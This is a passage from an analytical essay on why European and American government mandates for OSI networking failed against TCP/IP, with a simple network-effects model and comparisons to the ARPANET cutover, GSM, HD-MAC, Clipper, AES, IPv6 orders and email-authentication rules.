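Governments also supported OSI as industrial policy. The American government hoped to stimulate OSI products, but the Council's Decision explicitly aimed to make European manufacturers more competitive. Peter Tindemans, who chaired the policy group of COSINE, a European project to build OSI networks for researchers, said in 1988 that European industry should find in OSI "an opportunity to regain lost ground". He worried that manufacturers based in Europe were not yet leading the way. In Britain, a minister told Parliament about a three-year programme of £17 million for open standards and testing facilities, and a further £12 million to publicise open systems and encourage new products (Hansard, 1989).

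None of this kept TCP/IP out of the European market. In a March 2022 post to an internet history mailing list, Dave Crocker recalled managing engineers in the late 1980s at a company that developed both TCP/IP and OSI software. He met the most enthusiasm for OSI in Europe, which was also a major source of the company's TCP/IP revenue. One TCP/IP customer was the computer department of the International Organization for Standardization itself. The department's manager told Crocker that he had been given a job to do and had used the best solution available. When the company asked customers whether they wanted tools for moving from TCP/IP to OSI, they overwhelmingly wanted tools for moving from OSI to TCP/IP.

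Crocker was recalling events more than thirty years old, and customers of a company known for TCP/IP were not a random sample of European buyers. But Brian Carpenter, who worked on networks at CERN, gave a compatible account on the same list that day. CERN formally adopted an OSI strategy in 1985, the year one of its staff began to argue for TCP/IP, and publicly reversed it in 1989. Carpenter remembered one supplier quoting $50,000 for a licence to run OSI's connectionless protocol on a microprocessor. CERN is an intergovernmental laboratory that had chosen OSI for itself, so its reversal is better evidence about the products than about the force of any mandate.

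The universities' change of protocol is well documented, but the record is thin on the ministries and councils for which the British GOSIP was written. It does not show what they did with the OSI equipment they ordered, how often they claimed an exception under the Council's Decision, or whether anyone complained about them. Much of the testimony also comes from people who had taken sides, as Frode Greisen noted in his preface to Olivier Martin's history of European research networks. He wrote that ideally a participant would not write the history of a war, but the other side had already published its version.

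## Why the OSI mandates failed

US federal agencies and British universities both ended up using TCP/IP after their governments had chosen OSI. The engineers who took part mostly blame OSI's products, which were late, complicated and expensive. Historians focus more on who sat on the committees and who funded TCP/IP, and one former internet official gives Bill Clinton much of the credit for its success. Economists argue more generally that a buyer can have good reason to stay on the network everyone else uses, even when a newer one is better.

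### What a mandate changes for a private buyer

The standard model comes from Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*. They write the most a buyer will pay as r + v(y). Here r is what the product is worth to that buyer with nobody else on the network, y is the number of users the buyer expects the network to have, and v(y) is the extra value of reaching them. In their model each additional user adds less than the one before. A straight-line version is enough to show what a procurement mandate can do:

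value to a buyer = quality + v × share of other users the buyer can reach

Suppose that v is 10, that government agencies make up 20 percent of users, and that the other 80 percent are private and all run TCP/IP. A private buyer too small to affect these shares is considering OSI. It will switch only if OSI's advantage in quality, minus the cost of switching, outweighs the loss of contacts. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured v for the networks of the 1980s.

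If the agencies use OSI alone, a buyer on TCP/IP can reach the other private users, which is worth 10 × 0.8 = 8. On OSI the same buyer can reach only the agencies, which is worth 10 × 0.2 = 2. The buyer will therefore choose OSI only if its other advantages are worth more than 6. If the agencies run both sets of protocols, as the American mandate allowed, a buyer who stays on TCP/IP can reach everyone. If only a quarter of the agencies turn on their OSI software, a buyer who moves to OSI can reach only 5 percent of users.

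| What the agencies do | Value of contacts on TCP/IP | Value of contacts on OSI | OSI must be better by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use OSI alone | 10 × 0.80 = 8 | 10 × 0.20 = 2 | 6 |
| Run both | 10 × 1.00 = 10 | 10 × 0.20 = 2 | 8 |
| Run both, but only a quarter switch OSI on | 10 × 1.00 = 10 | 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 | 9.5 |

Without a mandate, the barrier would be 10. An exclusive mandate would therefore lower it by 4 points, and a mandate that most agencies satisfied only on paper would lower it by half a point.

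A government with a larger share of the market could do more, but only with an exclusive mandate. If the government's share is g, such a mandate makes contacts worth 10(1 − g) on TCP/IP and 10g on OSI, so OSI has to be better by more than 10(1 − 2g). That figure reaches zero when g is 50 percent. Above that share, private buyers would move to an OSI that was no better than TCP/IP, and each one who moved would make OSI more attractive to the next. If switching costs left OSI worse by 2, the government would need more than 60 percent. When agencies run both, OSI has to be better by more than 10(1 − g), so no government share short of the whole market could tip private buyers towards an OSI of equal quality.

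A private company could also run both OSI and TCP/IP. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, call this "multi-homing" and group it with converters as one way to achieve compatibility. Under an exclusive mandate, a company that added OSI to its TCP/IP network would gain access to the agencies, worth 2. If the agencies ran both, the company could already reach them over TCP/IP, so adding OSI would not connect it to anyone new.

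All this assumes that the buyer expects other private users to stay where they are. But Katz and Shapiro found that, with the same costs and tastes, the outcome can depend on what buyers expect. If they expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate. A mandate might therefore work by leading buyers to expect others to move. If the agencies used only OSI and quality were equal, a buyer who expected more than 37.5 percent of private users to move to OSI would do best to move too. The threshold is 50 percent if the agencies run both, and about 59 percent if only a quarter of them use OSI.

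In the late 1980s, many people expected OSI to win, but a buyer who expects a network to win in five years can still buy the one that works today. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, showed that waiting is tempting when a transition has to be gradual, because the first users to switch bear most of the disadvantage of being incompatible with everyone else. Users may then stay too long with an old standard, an effect called "excess inertia". Farrell and Saloner also identified the opposite danger, "excess momentum", in which users rush to a new standard and strand those who remain on the old one, so network effects alone do not guarantee that the established standard wins.

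### A market that was still open

The private market did not run entirely on TCP/IP in the late 1980s. *The Battle Between Standards*, by Maathuis and Smit, reports survey figures for traffic on multinational companies' networks. TCP/IP carried 15 percent in 1989 and an estimated 18 percent in 1991, while OSI's share rose from 2 percent to an estimated 4 percent. Around four-fifths of the traffic used something else, presumably mostly the proprietary systems of IBM and other manufacturers.

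That changes the result of the model. Keep the agencies at 20 percent, but suppose that only a fifth of private users, or 16 percent of all users, run TCP/IP. The remaining 64 percent have systems that connect to neither network. For one of these companies, choosing between the two for the first time:

- if the agencies use OSI alone, contacts are worth 2 on OSI and 1.6 on TCP/IP;
- if the agencies run both, they are worth 2 on OSI and 3.6 on TCP/IP;
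- if only a quarter of those agencies switch OSI on, they are worth 0.5 on OSI and 3.6 on TCP/IP.

So a government with a fifth of the market might have tipped the market toward OSI if it had acted early and bought only OSI products. This is a rough indication, because traffic is not the same as users and multinational companies were only part of the market. But it suggests that the permission to keep TCP/IP was a more serious weakness than the first calculation implied.

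The calculation also assumes that the agencies had an OSI network to move to. In 1989 they mostly did not.

### Why OSI was late

Email is a good example of the problem because companies badly needed a common standard for it. In 1992, British Petroleum still had eleven email systems for about 33,000 users, connected by gateways. Work on a common standard had begun in 1978, and OSI's version, X.400, came out in 1984 with strong support from governments and manufacturers. Jakobs describes in detail what went wrong in *Why Then Did the X.400 E-mail Standard Fail?*

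The telephone administrations' standards body published its standards only once every four years, so in 1984 it had to release X.400 unfinished or wait until 1988. It released a 327-page version with sketchy security features and some other parts missing. The 1988 version ran to 580 pages. X.400 also needed other OSI protocols beneath it, one of which was not yet fully specified. The purpose of X.400 was to let messages pass between different vendors' systems, but the first products were often too incompatible to do this.

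X.400's designers had assumed large computers that ran day and night, so the first version had no separate place to store messages for a machine that was off. Then companies bought personal computers, which people switched off when they went home. The designers' aims changed too. They had set out to build a backbone between existing email systems but came to want X.400 on every desk. By the mid-1980s, desktop users were already using email systems that ran on office networks.

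Some of the complexity served the telephone administrations more than their customers. X.400 distinguished between public and private email carriers. Jakobs says this was mainly so that international messages would pass through the administrations' systems and earn them money. An address had to name the carrier, and some people's business cards listed several long addresses that differed only in the carrier.

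The committees made similar compromises elsewhere in OSI, for example by allowing both connection-based and connectionless packet delivery. In 1987 the trade magazine *Data Communications* reported that fully testing one OSI transport protocol would take 100 million scenarios. According to Maathuis and Smit, some manufacturers cut costs by leaving functions out, which made their products less compatible with those of other manufacturers.

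Jakobs uses the dates to reject the popular view that the internet killed OSI. In 1986, two years after X.400 appeared, the internet had only about 2,000 computers, most of them in the United States. It was roughly twice the size of JANET, the British universities' network, and hardly threatened a standard backed by most Western governments. He also doubts that X.400 failed because it ignored the systems people already had, since its original purpose was to connect them. He concedes that X.400 was expensive to adopt because it required installing other OSI protocols, and that the internet eventually delivered the final blow.

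His dates are strong evidence that OSI was in trouble before it had a large rival. The case would be weaker if buyers had ignored good OSI products in the mid-1980s. The closest product was X.25, which the telephone administrations had standardised in 1976 and OSI later absorbed. It had many users, including banks and research networks, but it also had national telephone monopolies to sell it.

### Open committees and a closed group

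In *The Internet That Wasn't* (IEEE Spectrum, 2013), the historian Andrew Russell traces OSI's delays to its openness. The formal rules let any interested party take part. Delegates from ten countries came to the first full meeting in 1978, many with products to protect. Every proposal had to pass through four stages before it became a standard. People even complained about the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply".

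IBM also took part in the OSI negotiations, although one of OSI's purposes was to help other companies compete with it. John Day, a member of the US delegation, recalled that IBM's representatives intervened expertly in the other delegates' quarrels and "played them like a violin". IBM's behaviour fits Katz and Shapiro's model, in which companies with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even when it would leave society better off.

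TCP/IP had an easier start, though Vint Cerf had first tried the international route. In 1975 he and the French engineer Louis Pouzin submitted a protocol to the telephone administrations' standards body, which rejected it as risky and untested. Cerf then joined the US Defense Department's research agency, where he and Robert Kahn directed the work of a small community of contractors. They had ample money and only one sponsor to satisfy. Russell's book chapter on the subject is titled *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s* (2014).

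Dave Crocker, who had managed the development of both kinds of software, thinks Russell misunderstood how the internet group worked. In *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (2026), a post to an internet history mailing list, he argues that central funding did not mean central decision-making. The sponsor sometimes stepped in at important moments, but day-to-day decisions needed agreement among very independent people. He thinks the important difference was how much agreement each group required. The OSI committees sought unanimity, whereas the internet engineers wanted "rough consensus", meaning strongly dominant agreement, and could go ahead despite a few objections. The internet engineers were also in a hurry and tended to build prototypes while still writing the specification.

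An earlier post, Crocker's *OSI* (2013), adds that the two groups handled lists of requirements differently. Suppose one company wants email with delivery receipts and billing, and another wants email with encryption. The OSI group would take the union of the lists and specify all four things. The internet group would take the intersection, plain email, then release it and add to it after people had used it.

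The disagreement is about whether the internet's methods would have worked as quickly with all of OSI's interested parties taking part. Some of Crocker's own recollections support Russell. He believes he was the first commercial participant in the IETF without a government contract, in 1986 or 1987. By then TCP/IP was more than a decade old. He also says that most internet standards work now takes years, as OSI's did. Jakobs cites a 2004 review, commissioned by the IETF, which found that the organisation had trouble with large or complex problems and had not adapted to its growth. If the process slowed as more people and interests joined, the early group probably owed some of its speed to being small.

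But committee size does not fully explain OSI's failure. Russell notes that many successful standards come from committees, and even a large committee could have published a short first version. OSI's committees chose to include everything, a choice their members' competing interests made likely but not inevitable.

### The revolt of 1992

Russell and Crocker also disagree about a 1992 dispute among internet engineers. The Internet Protocol was reaching its limits in addressing and routing, and its engineers needed a replacement. The board that oversaw the internet's technical development favoured one candidate, OSI's connectionless protocol, CLNP.

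In Russell's account, the hundreds of engineers who met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that July "howled in protest and then sacked their leaders for their heresy". He presents this as the classic example of a bias that led them to reject any technical insight from OSI. Crocker, a member of the group that steered the IETF's work, called this "a gross mischaracterization". He thought CLNP had a reasonable chance against the other candidates. He says people were angry because the board, after years of frustrating them with how it used its authority, picked a winner before they had finished evaluating the options.

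Crocker was there, but he also belonged to the community that Russell was criticising. Records from before and after the meeting would be better evidence than either man's summary. They would support Crocker if they showed that the engineers treated CLNP as a serious candidate both before and after the revolt, and Russell if they showed that the engineers dropped it at once without examining its merits.

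In either case, the revolt came too late to explain why the mandates failed. Most British universities had already switched to TCP/IP, and OSI's products had been late for years. But the revolt does limit Russell's argument about closed design, because the engineers had removed their leaders for deciding without them and were no longer working in an autocracy. That same year, the internet engineer David Clark summed up their principles in a phrase that Russell quoted in the title of another article, *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* (2006).

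### Public money and free code

The US government also funded OSI's rival, TCP/IP. In the early 1980s, according to Russell, two defence agencies subsidised researchers to write TCP/IP software for popular operating systems, including the version of Unix from the University of California, Berkeley. Many universities therefore got TCP/IP without having to choose it. In 1985, according to Maathuis and Smit, the National Science Foundation required universities that took its money for an internet connection to run TCP/IP on their networks and give access to all "qualified users".

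The Foundation's rule was also a mandate, and it was stronger than GOSIP in the respect that matters most in the model, because it governed what a network ran rather than what a buyer asked for. One part of the government therefore required people to use TCP/IP three years before another told agencies to specify OSI.

Public funding also made TCP/IP cheap. Companies could implement it for free, but had to buy paper copies of the OSI standards. Marc Levilion, an IBM engineer in France, told Russell in 2012 that TCP/IP was "free, available, you just have to load it", while OSI was more complete and elaborate but expensive. Over time, cheap documents also helped TCP/IP spread, because students could afford to learn it and take that knowledge to their employers.

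Subsidies don't fully explain TCP/IP's success, because it also sold to buyers who spent their own money, as the European sales of Crocker's company show. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) stresses the role of start-ups such as 3Com and Cisco, which grew by selling to large organisations that wanted to connect their computers. It argues that by 1988 these companies and their customers had helped create the conditions for network effects.

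This also casts doubt on Russell's remark that OSI was "the only game in town" for businesses in the 1980s. The government-funded internet backbone did not accept commercial traffic until 1992, as he says, but a company could run TCP/IP on its own network without using the backbone, and the survey of multinationals suggests that many did. Public money produced the first users and the free code, and commercial demand then spread TCP/IP to companies with no connection to government research.

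### Did the Clinton administration decide it?

Anthony Rutkowski, a former executive director of the Internet Society, gives a political explanation in CircleID's *How the Clinton “Village” Transformed Internet Paradigms*. He writes that OSI was still "poised to inherit the world" in 1992. Then Clinton won the election and brought in staff who had used email in the campaign. They asked the telephone company Sprint for TCP/IP service at the White House as soon as possible. Clinton told his cabinet that every agency must have a website and suggested that visiting foreign leaders do the same.

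Crocker replied in a comment on the article that OSI had already lost by the time Clinton took office in January 1993. Rutkowski conceded that most of OSI was failing in the market by then, but maintained that the new administration had influenced how fast and how far TCP/IP spread.

The dates support Crocker. British universities switched under a Conservative government, before the American election, and CERN abandoned its OSI strategy in 1989. Rutkowski's weaker claim is plausible, and the administration may also have sped up the formal end of the American mandate, since the White House budget office was among those that asked for the 1993 review. But that review was a response to what agencies were already doing.

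### Was it lock-in?

TCP/IP might have won because it was better, or because it had users first. Economists have argued about this kind of question since the 1980s. Paul David argued that QWERTY was an inferior keyboard layout that typists and manufacturers were locked into because it was already established. W. Brian Arthur developed a more general theory in which each adoption of a technology makes the next more likely, so small early accidents can determine which technology wins.

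Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that past decisions constrain later ones, but argue that this alone does not show that a market failed. A family may stay in a house that has become too small, and a company may regret a purchase that looked sensible at the time. In their view, a market fails only if people end up with a worse option when they knew of a better one and could have had it. Liebowitz and Margolis call this third-degree path dependence, and found no example in the cases they studied, including QWERTY. They also argue that owners and contracts can often deal with network effects. For example, the owner of a new network could pay the first users to join and earn the money back later, but OSI had no owner to do this.

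Maathuis and Smit tested this argument on OSI by collecting what experts wrote in technical magazines at the time. Those experts were more divided than TCP/IP's later success suggests. In May 1988, William Stallings wrote that TCP/IP's programs for file transfer, email and remote login were "years behind" their OSI counterparts in features. Another writer reported in 1987 that different companies' versions of TCP/IP were often incompatible, especially for remote login. TCP/IP was also weak on security, but it was available, cheap and proven, while OSI was slow and its products were expensive and often incomplete. Maathuis and Smit concluded that the evidence favoured TCP/IP in many respects, and that OSI was therefore not a better product that lost through lock-in.

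They also point to users who changed networks, such as Dutch universities, whose existing network had not locked them in. SURFnet, which connected these universities, had been built on X.25 but added a TCP/IP backbone in 1992. To counter official support for OSI, it even published a pamphlet to show that TCP/IP ran nearly five times faster on its own than inside X.25 packets.

This evidence can't fully separate quality from network effects. SURFnet's universities were leaving a smaller network for a larger one, as network effects would predict. Maathuis and Smit also count the wide supply of people who knew TCP/IP among its advantages, and attribute that supply to its large installed base. Liebowitz and Margolis's own definition excludes such advantages because it compares two products as if they had the same market share, which in the model above means comparing quality alone. The same problem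 arises with software. Users demanded TCP/IP partly because it ran graphics programs that OSI did not, but programmers write more software for systems with more users, as Katz and Shapiro explain. Maathuis and Smit acknowledge that reviewers may have mixed quality and network effects together, and suggest interviewing the network managers who made the decisions.

Even so, the case for harmful lock-in is weak. It would require an OSI network that people could have bought and that was better than TCP/IP at the same size. Some of OSI's designs may have been better, but few OSI products were available to buy.

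### Which causes were necessary

A cause was necessary if the mandates would probably have succeeded without it. OSI's lack of affordable, compatible products most clearly meets this test. The mandates would probably have succeeded if such products had been on sale in 1985, when the internet was tiny, the business market was full of incompatible proprietary systems, and governments were ready to buy. NIST came close to saying this in a February 1994 comparison that Maathuis and Smit quote. It wrote that things might have been quite different if competitively priced OSI products had been widely available before the internet protocols became "so solidly entrenched".

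OSI's failure also required a usable alternative, since agencies and universities would otherwise have had to wait for OSI. Networks other than TCP/IP could have filled that role. Office email systems had reached desktops before X.400 without relying on TCP/IP, and many agencies could have stayed with proprietary networks. TCP/IP therefore probably needed public funding to win, but OSI could probably have failed without that funding.

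The openness of OSI's committees contributed to the mandates' failure by making the standards larger and slower to develop. Openness alone was probably not enough to cause the mandates to fail, because the same committees could have published a smaller set of protocols first.

The weak wording of the American mandate also contributed to OSI's failure, but stricter wording would not have saved it in 1990, when OSI could not yet replace the services agencies were using. JANET's managers had more control than NIST and refused to offer TCP/IP until 1991, but this only delayed the switch to TCP/IP. An exclusive mandate might have moved the market to OSI if good OSI products had existed while most companies were still using proprietary systems. By the time the products improved, many of those companies had TCP/IP.

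Network effects contributed little to OSI's first failures, when TCP/IP also had few users. They mattered more in the 1990s, when the size of the internet made it hard for OSI to recover even as more OSI products came out.

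## Compatibility mandates that won and others that lost

TCP/IP, the protocol that beat OSI, got its start partly through a government mandate. The ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network, originally ran on a protocol called NCP. On 1 January 1983 its operators began to block NCP, and computers without TCP/IP started to lose their connections. A government could therefore impose a network protocol, at least on a network it owned. Later mandates for mobile phones, television, encryption, chargers, internet addresses and bulk email help explain why that order worked and GOSIP did not.

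### How the ARPANET changed protocol

NCP could not serve the radio and satellite networks that the Department of Defense's research agency began to fund in the 1970s. Work on a protocol to connect all of them started in 1973 and produced TCP/IP. *DoD Policy on Standardization of Host-to-Host Protocols for Data Communications Networks* (1982) restated a 1978 order that required TCP/IP on any of the department's packet networks that might have to exchange data with another. A central office could grant exceptions, but only for networks that would never need to connect. Under GOSIP, agencies decided on exceptions themselves.

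Postel's *NCP/TCP transition plan* (1981) set out the schedule for moving the ARPANET from NCP to TCP/IP. Each organisation had to start converting its computers by January 1982, and any new computer was to use TCP/IP alone. Postel wrote that the protocols alone were not enough, so each site also had to provide remote login, file transfer and email over them. During 1982 a few relay computers would run both protocols and pass traffic between sites that had only one. The relays and NCP would both stop on 1 January 1983.

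The plan allowed sites to run both protocols in the meantime, as GOSIP did later. Postel saw this as a way to keep the network usable. He estimated the load on the relays by multiplying the number of NCP-only computers by the number of TCP-only ones. If the first 200 computers had split evenly, the load would have been 100 × 100 = 10,000. With many of them running both, he expected it to peak at 85 × 45 = 3,825 in September 1982. He called these figures speculative. By his forecast, 170 of the 250 computers would be running both protocols on the last day of 1982 and none the next day, whereas GOSIP set no end date for running both.

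The operators also had a way to enforce the deadline. In *Question*, Malis (2020) recalls writing a filter for the network's packet switches that could drop NCP packets from any computer he chose. He spent New Year's Day 1983 turning off NCP for sites that were not on the research agency's list of exemptions, and telling the unhappy site managers who called how to apply for a temporary exemption. They already knew that he could cut them off, because the operators had blocked NCP twice in 1982. *Arpanet Protocol Thread* (Nedved, Lamb, Wactlar and colleagues, 1982) includes notices to computer users at Carnegie Mellon University that announced a four-hour shutdown on 1 October and a 48-hour one from 13 December.

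Vint Cerf had spent almost five years getting TCP/IP written for as many operating systems as possible. According to his *NCP to TCP/IP Transition* (2009), he pushed for a compulsory switch only after those versions existed. The Carnegie Mellon notices suggest the preparation was less complete. Nine days before the deadline, the university had reasonably stable TCP/IP connections to only a handful of other sites. Two of its four main operating systems had no working TCP/IP, and the manufacturer of one had released the software on 15 December. The university expected several months of poor service. Malis does not remember when he finished blocking NCP, but other sites' exemptions evidently lasted well beyond New Year's Day.

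So the order succeeded even though many sites missed the deadline. No site could stay on NCP for good, because the network's operators could see which protocol each site used and could cut it off. NIST could neither see which protocols agencies used on their own networks nor cut them off.

The ARPANET was also an unusually easy place to impose a protocol. The Defense Department owned the network, had paid for both protocols and was replacing its own earlier choice. The network had only about 400 computers in 1983, according to InternetNews' *30 Years of TCP/IP Dominance Began with a Deadline*. The department did not expect to keep TCP/IP forever. The same 1982 memorandum told officials to work towards replacing the military's own standards with equivalent ones from outside, which OSI later promised to provide.

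### GSM and HD-MAC

In 1986 and 1987 the European Community issued two directives that used radio frequencies to spread a common standard, one for satellite television and one for mobile phones. Both were meant to overcome incompatible national systems and create a larger market for manufacturers, but only the mobile phone directive succeeded.

In the 1980s most western European countries had one analogue mobile phone system each, and a phone from one country often did not work in the next. In 1982 the national telephone administrations set up a working party, the Groupe Spécial Mobile or GSM, to design a digital replacement. In *Council Directive 87/372/EEC* (1987), the Council of the European Communities required member states to reserve two 9-megahertz frequency bands for a pan-European digital service by 1 January 1991, and to plan for the service to take over the surrounding bands as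 demand grew. The directive required a common specification that would let subscribers use the service in any member state, but it did not name GSM.

The directive bound governments, but the phone companies had to build the networks. In September 1987, fifteen of them signed an agreement whose main promises were to build their next networks to the common standard and to open them in 1991, according to Ericsson's *All agreed*, a manufacturer's history. Stephen Temple, who led the work on the agreement, said that the first promise created a market manufacturers could plan for and the second "gave it momentum". France had held out for a different design favoured by its manufacturer Alcatel. The other countries accepted a few French changes to the specification, which the Swedish engineer Östen Mäkitalo called trivial. Pelkmans, in *The GSM standard*, attributes GSM's success largely to this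 kind of coordination between public and private bodies.

*Standards in wireless telephone networks* (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2003) reports that GSM had more than a million users in Europe by the end of 1993, and that every European country had at least one GSM operator by March 1995. By then, the United States had only just finished its first auction of frequencies for digital phones. American regulators let operators choose among four standards, and by 2003 three of these had nearly equal nationwide coverage.

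GSM also faced weaker network effects than OSI. Phone companies connect their networks to each other, so the first GSM subscriber could already call anyone with a telephone. In the model used above for TCP/IP and OSI, switching to GSM meant losing almost no contacts. A common standard gave subscribers service abroad and cheaper equipment, but they did not need it to reach each other. For the same reason, Gandal and colleagues doubt that compatibility matters much where networks are connected and coverage is good. They leave open whether Europe's policy served consumers better than the American one.

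Europe's next mobile mandate had a worse start. The European Union told its members to introduce third-generation services by the end of 2002. European operators and manufacturers mostly supported a standard called WCDMA, which was largely incompatible with GSM networks. Europe's telecommunications standards body had approved it in 1999, well before any equipment was available, and no operator in the Union met the deadline with it. At the end of January 2003, WCDMA had about 160,000 subscribers worldwide, while its rival CDMA2000, a fairly simple upgrade of an existing American system, had almost 32 million. An order could reserve frequencies and set deadlines, but it could not ensure that equipment arrived on time. The mandate failed on its date but not on its choice of standard, since WCDMA later spread widely.

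European television was similarly divided, with some countries using the PAL colour system and others SECAM. In the early 1980s broadcasters' engineers designed a successor for satellites, called MAC. In 1986 the Council of the European Communities made MAC compulsory for direct satellite broadcasting (*Council Directive 86/529/EEC*), but the directive defined this as broadcasting in the band from 11.7 to 12.5 gigahertz. Satellites broadcasting outside that band could keep using PAL.

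Astra, a private satellite company in Luxembourg, did that. It launched its first satellite at the end of 1988, and Rupert Murdoch's Sky leased the first channels. Kleinsteuber (1995), in *New Media Technologies in Europe*, reports that Astra claimed about fifteen million households by late 1994. Viewers could watch on the television they already had, with an antenna that by then cost 200 ECU or less. In 1991 the first sets for D2-MAC, the intermediate version of the new standard, cost about 10,000 Deutschmarks in Germany. Manufacturers sold only "a few thousand" wide-screen sets there in the first two years. Broadcasters that had obeyed the directive, such as the British company BSB, lost heavily.

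Manufacturers had meanwhile developed HD-MAC, a high-definition version, with a research and development budget of 625 million ECU. The Community tried to rescue the plan with the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 92/38/EEC* (1992), which looked much stricter but had several exceptions. Any high-definition broadcast that was not fully digital had to use HD-MAC, and any new satellite service after 1 January 1995 had to use D2-MAC. But existing services could continue unchanged, and new ones could also transmit in PAL. The duty on new services would apply only if governments first agreed to subsidise them. Fully digital broadcasts needed only to use a system approved by the European standards body.

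The subsidies were the first part to fail. Britain, which had few television manufacturers of its own and many commercial broadcasters, opposed a plan to spend 850 million ECU. A summit in December 1992 ended the policy, and the next month Philips announced that it would stop making HD-MAC sets. *Digital Television in Europe and Japan* (Hart, 1999) dates the formal end of HD-MAC to June 1993. The European Parliament's *Use of standards for the transmission of television signals* (1994) records a first vote to repeal the directive less than two years after its adoption.

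Closing the gap in the 1986 directive would probably not have saved HD-MAC, even though MAC, unlike GSM, did not have its frequencies to itself. Wood (1995), an engineer at the European Broadcasting Union, says in *Satellites, science and success* that HD-MAC took about five years to develop, and that digital compression improved so much in that time that a partly analogue system was out of date before it went on sale. When the union showed the public HD-MAC pictures of an Olympic Games, people liked them but would not pay anything near the likely price of a set. Philips, Thomson and the French research ministry wanted to ban PAL after 1994, which would have forced millions of viewers to replace working equipment with something they did not want at that price.

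Wood also blames the way the two systems were designed. Broadcasters developed MAC with little help from manufacturers, and manufacturers developed HD-MAC at first without broadcasters, so each time half the industry had no stake in the result. The Digital Video Broadcasting group, which came next, included both. It started in 1993 with about 120 members, finished its satellite standard in roughly six months and left out high definition because broadcasters could not see how to make money from it. Its first services began within about two years. Wood's employer ran the group's office, so he had reason to praise it, but Hart also describes its standards as widely accepted. The group's members had first asked what viewers would buy, and its success owed little to compulsion.

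### AES and the Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government's standard cipher from the 1970s was the Data Encryption Standard (DES). In the 1990s the government backed two new encryption standards, seven years apart, and one succeeded while the other failed.

The first was the Escrowed Encryption Standard, known to the public as Clipper, after the chip designed for it. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key so that police and intelligence agencies with legal authority could decode what the chip encrypted. The cipher was secret. NIST (1994) described use of the standard as "totally voluntary", even for federal agencies. The standard had little legal effect beyond letting agencies specify Clipper devices without first waiving the requirement to use DES.

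Hardly anyone wanted encryptors built on the Clipper chip. According to Crypto Museum, AT&T made the only telephone encryptor that used it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher, published a design flaw that let users encrypt calls while defeating the government's access. Campaigners argued that criminals would use something else, and other strong encryption was easy to get. Crypto Museum credits free programs such as PGP with Clipper's failure and presents them as a response to the chip, but PGP came out in 1991, two years before the government announced Clipper. The archived copy of NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) shows that NIST withdrew it as obsolete only in October 2015.

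NIST chose the next cipher in public. According to NIST's *AES Development*, the agency asked in September 1997 for ciphers that anyone could inspect and use without paying royalties. Cryptographers from several countries submitted 15 candidates, and outside experts spent two rounds trying to break them and comparing their speed. NIST cut the field to five in 1999. In October 2000 it picked Rijndael, designed by two Belgians, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001.

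NIST's *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 197, Advanced Encryption Standard* (2001) made AES binding on federal agencies that protected sensitive unclassified information. Private companies did not have to use it, but vendors were competing to have products tested even before the standard was final. They "all want to be first", an official said in Route Fifty's *NIST goes public to keep federal secrets* (2001), contrasting this with the fight over Clipper. By 2020 NIST's testing programme had validated more than 5,700 implementations, and most modern processors have special instructions for AES. The number of validated products is weak evidence of use, as GOSIP's register showed, but the processor instructions show that manufacturers expected heavy use of the cipher.

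Clipper was voluntary, so its failure does not show what a binding order would have done. Comparing it with AES does show how much the method of selection mattered. Clipper's customers had to trust a secret cipher from a government that openly wanted to read their messages, whereas anyone could check AES, and many of the people best able to criticise it had helped choose it.

### Chargers, internet addresses and bulk email

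The European common charger rule had most of the advantages that GOSIP lacked, since it required a connector that already worked and barred new phones with any other charging socket. When it took effect for phones, Apple stopped EU sales of the older models that used its own Lightning socket. The law let customers keep using their Lightning cables but stopped new phones from adding to the installed base of Lightning devices.

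The US government's orders on internet addresses have been less successful. IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol that won in the 1990s, has only about four billion addresses. IPv6, the replacement that the internet's engineers designed after the revolt of 1992, has vastly more, but a computer with only one version cannot communicate directly with a computer that has only the other. In 2005 the White House budget office told agencies to have their main networks ready for IPv6 by June 2008. An agency could comply by sending test traffic across its network, and did not have to keep using IPv6 afterwards. A second order, in 2010, required agencies to put IPv6 into use on their public websites and other outward-facing services by the end of September 2012, and on internal computers that connected to the internet two years later.

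Both orders let agencies keep running IPv4 alongside IPv6, and everyone they needed to reach still used IPv4, so they had little reason to hurry. In 2020 the budget office decided that running both indefinitely was too complicated. Its third order required agencies to run only IPv6 on at least 20 percent of their networked equipment by September 2023, 50 percent by September 2024 and 80 percent by September 2025.

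The 2020 targets are the closest the government has come to the ARPANET's method, because equipment counts only when the agency has turned IPv4 off. But agencies report their own progress, and no operator can cut off those that fall behind. InternetNews points out that a sudden switch like that of 1983 is impossible on a network with many millions of computers. Outside government, Google's measurements show roughly half of its users connecting over IPv6. The shortage of IPv4 addresses, particularly at phone and broadband companies, probably did more to spread IPv6 than federal purchasing did. After more than two decades of orders, the federal mandate has neither clearly won nor lost.

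Private companies can impose such mandates too. Anyone can put a false sender's address on an email. Companies had for years had standard ways to prove that a message came from them, but many did not use them. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that bulk senders would have to use three of these methods from February 2024. One lists the servers allowed to send for a company, another adds a digital signature, and the third, DMARC, lets the company specify how receivers should handle messages that fail the checks. Google's rule applied to anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Microsoft introduced similar rules for Outlook in 2025.

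The companies had no legal authority over senders, but they controlled the mailboxes. Google first delayed some of the messages that broke the rules, then began rejecting a share of them. It later reported that unauthenticated mail to Gmail users had fallen by 65 percent. The figure is Google's own, but Google could measure this mail directly. A sender can still satisfy Google with a DMARC policy of "none", which means it requests no action from receivers against forged messages, so the rule did more to make senders identify themselves than to make them stop impostors.

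### What separated the winners from the losers

| Mandate | Who had to comply | Was the old option closed? | Did working products exist? | Rival's installed base | How non-compliance showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP on the ARPANET, 1983 | Every computer on the network | Yes, with temporary exemptions | Yes, though late for some machines | A few hundred computers | The network dropped their packets | Won |
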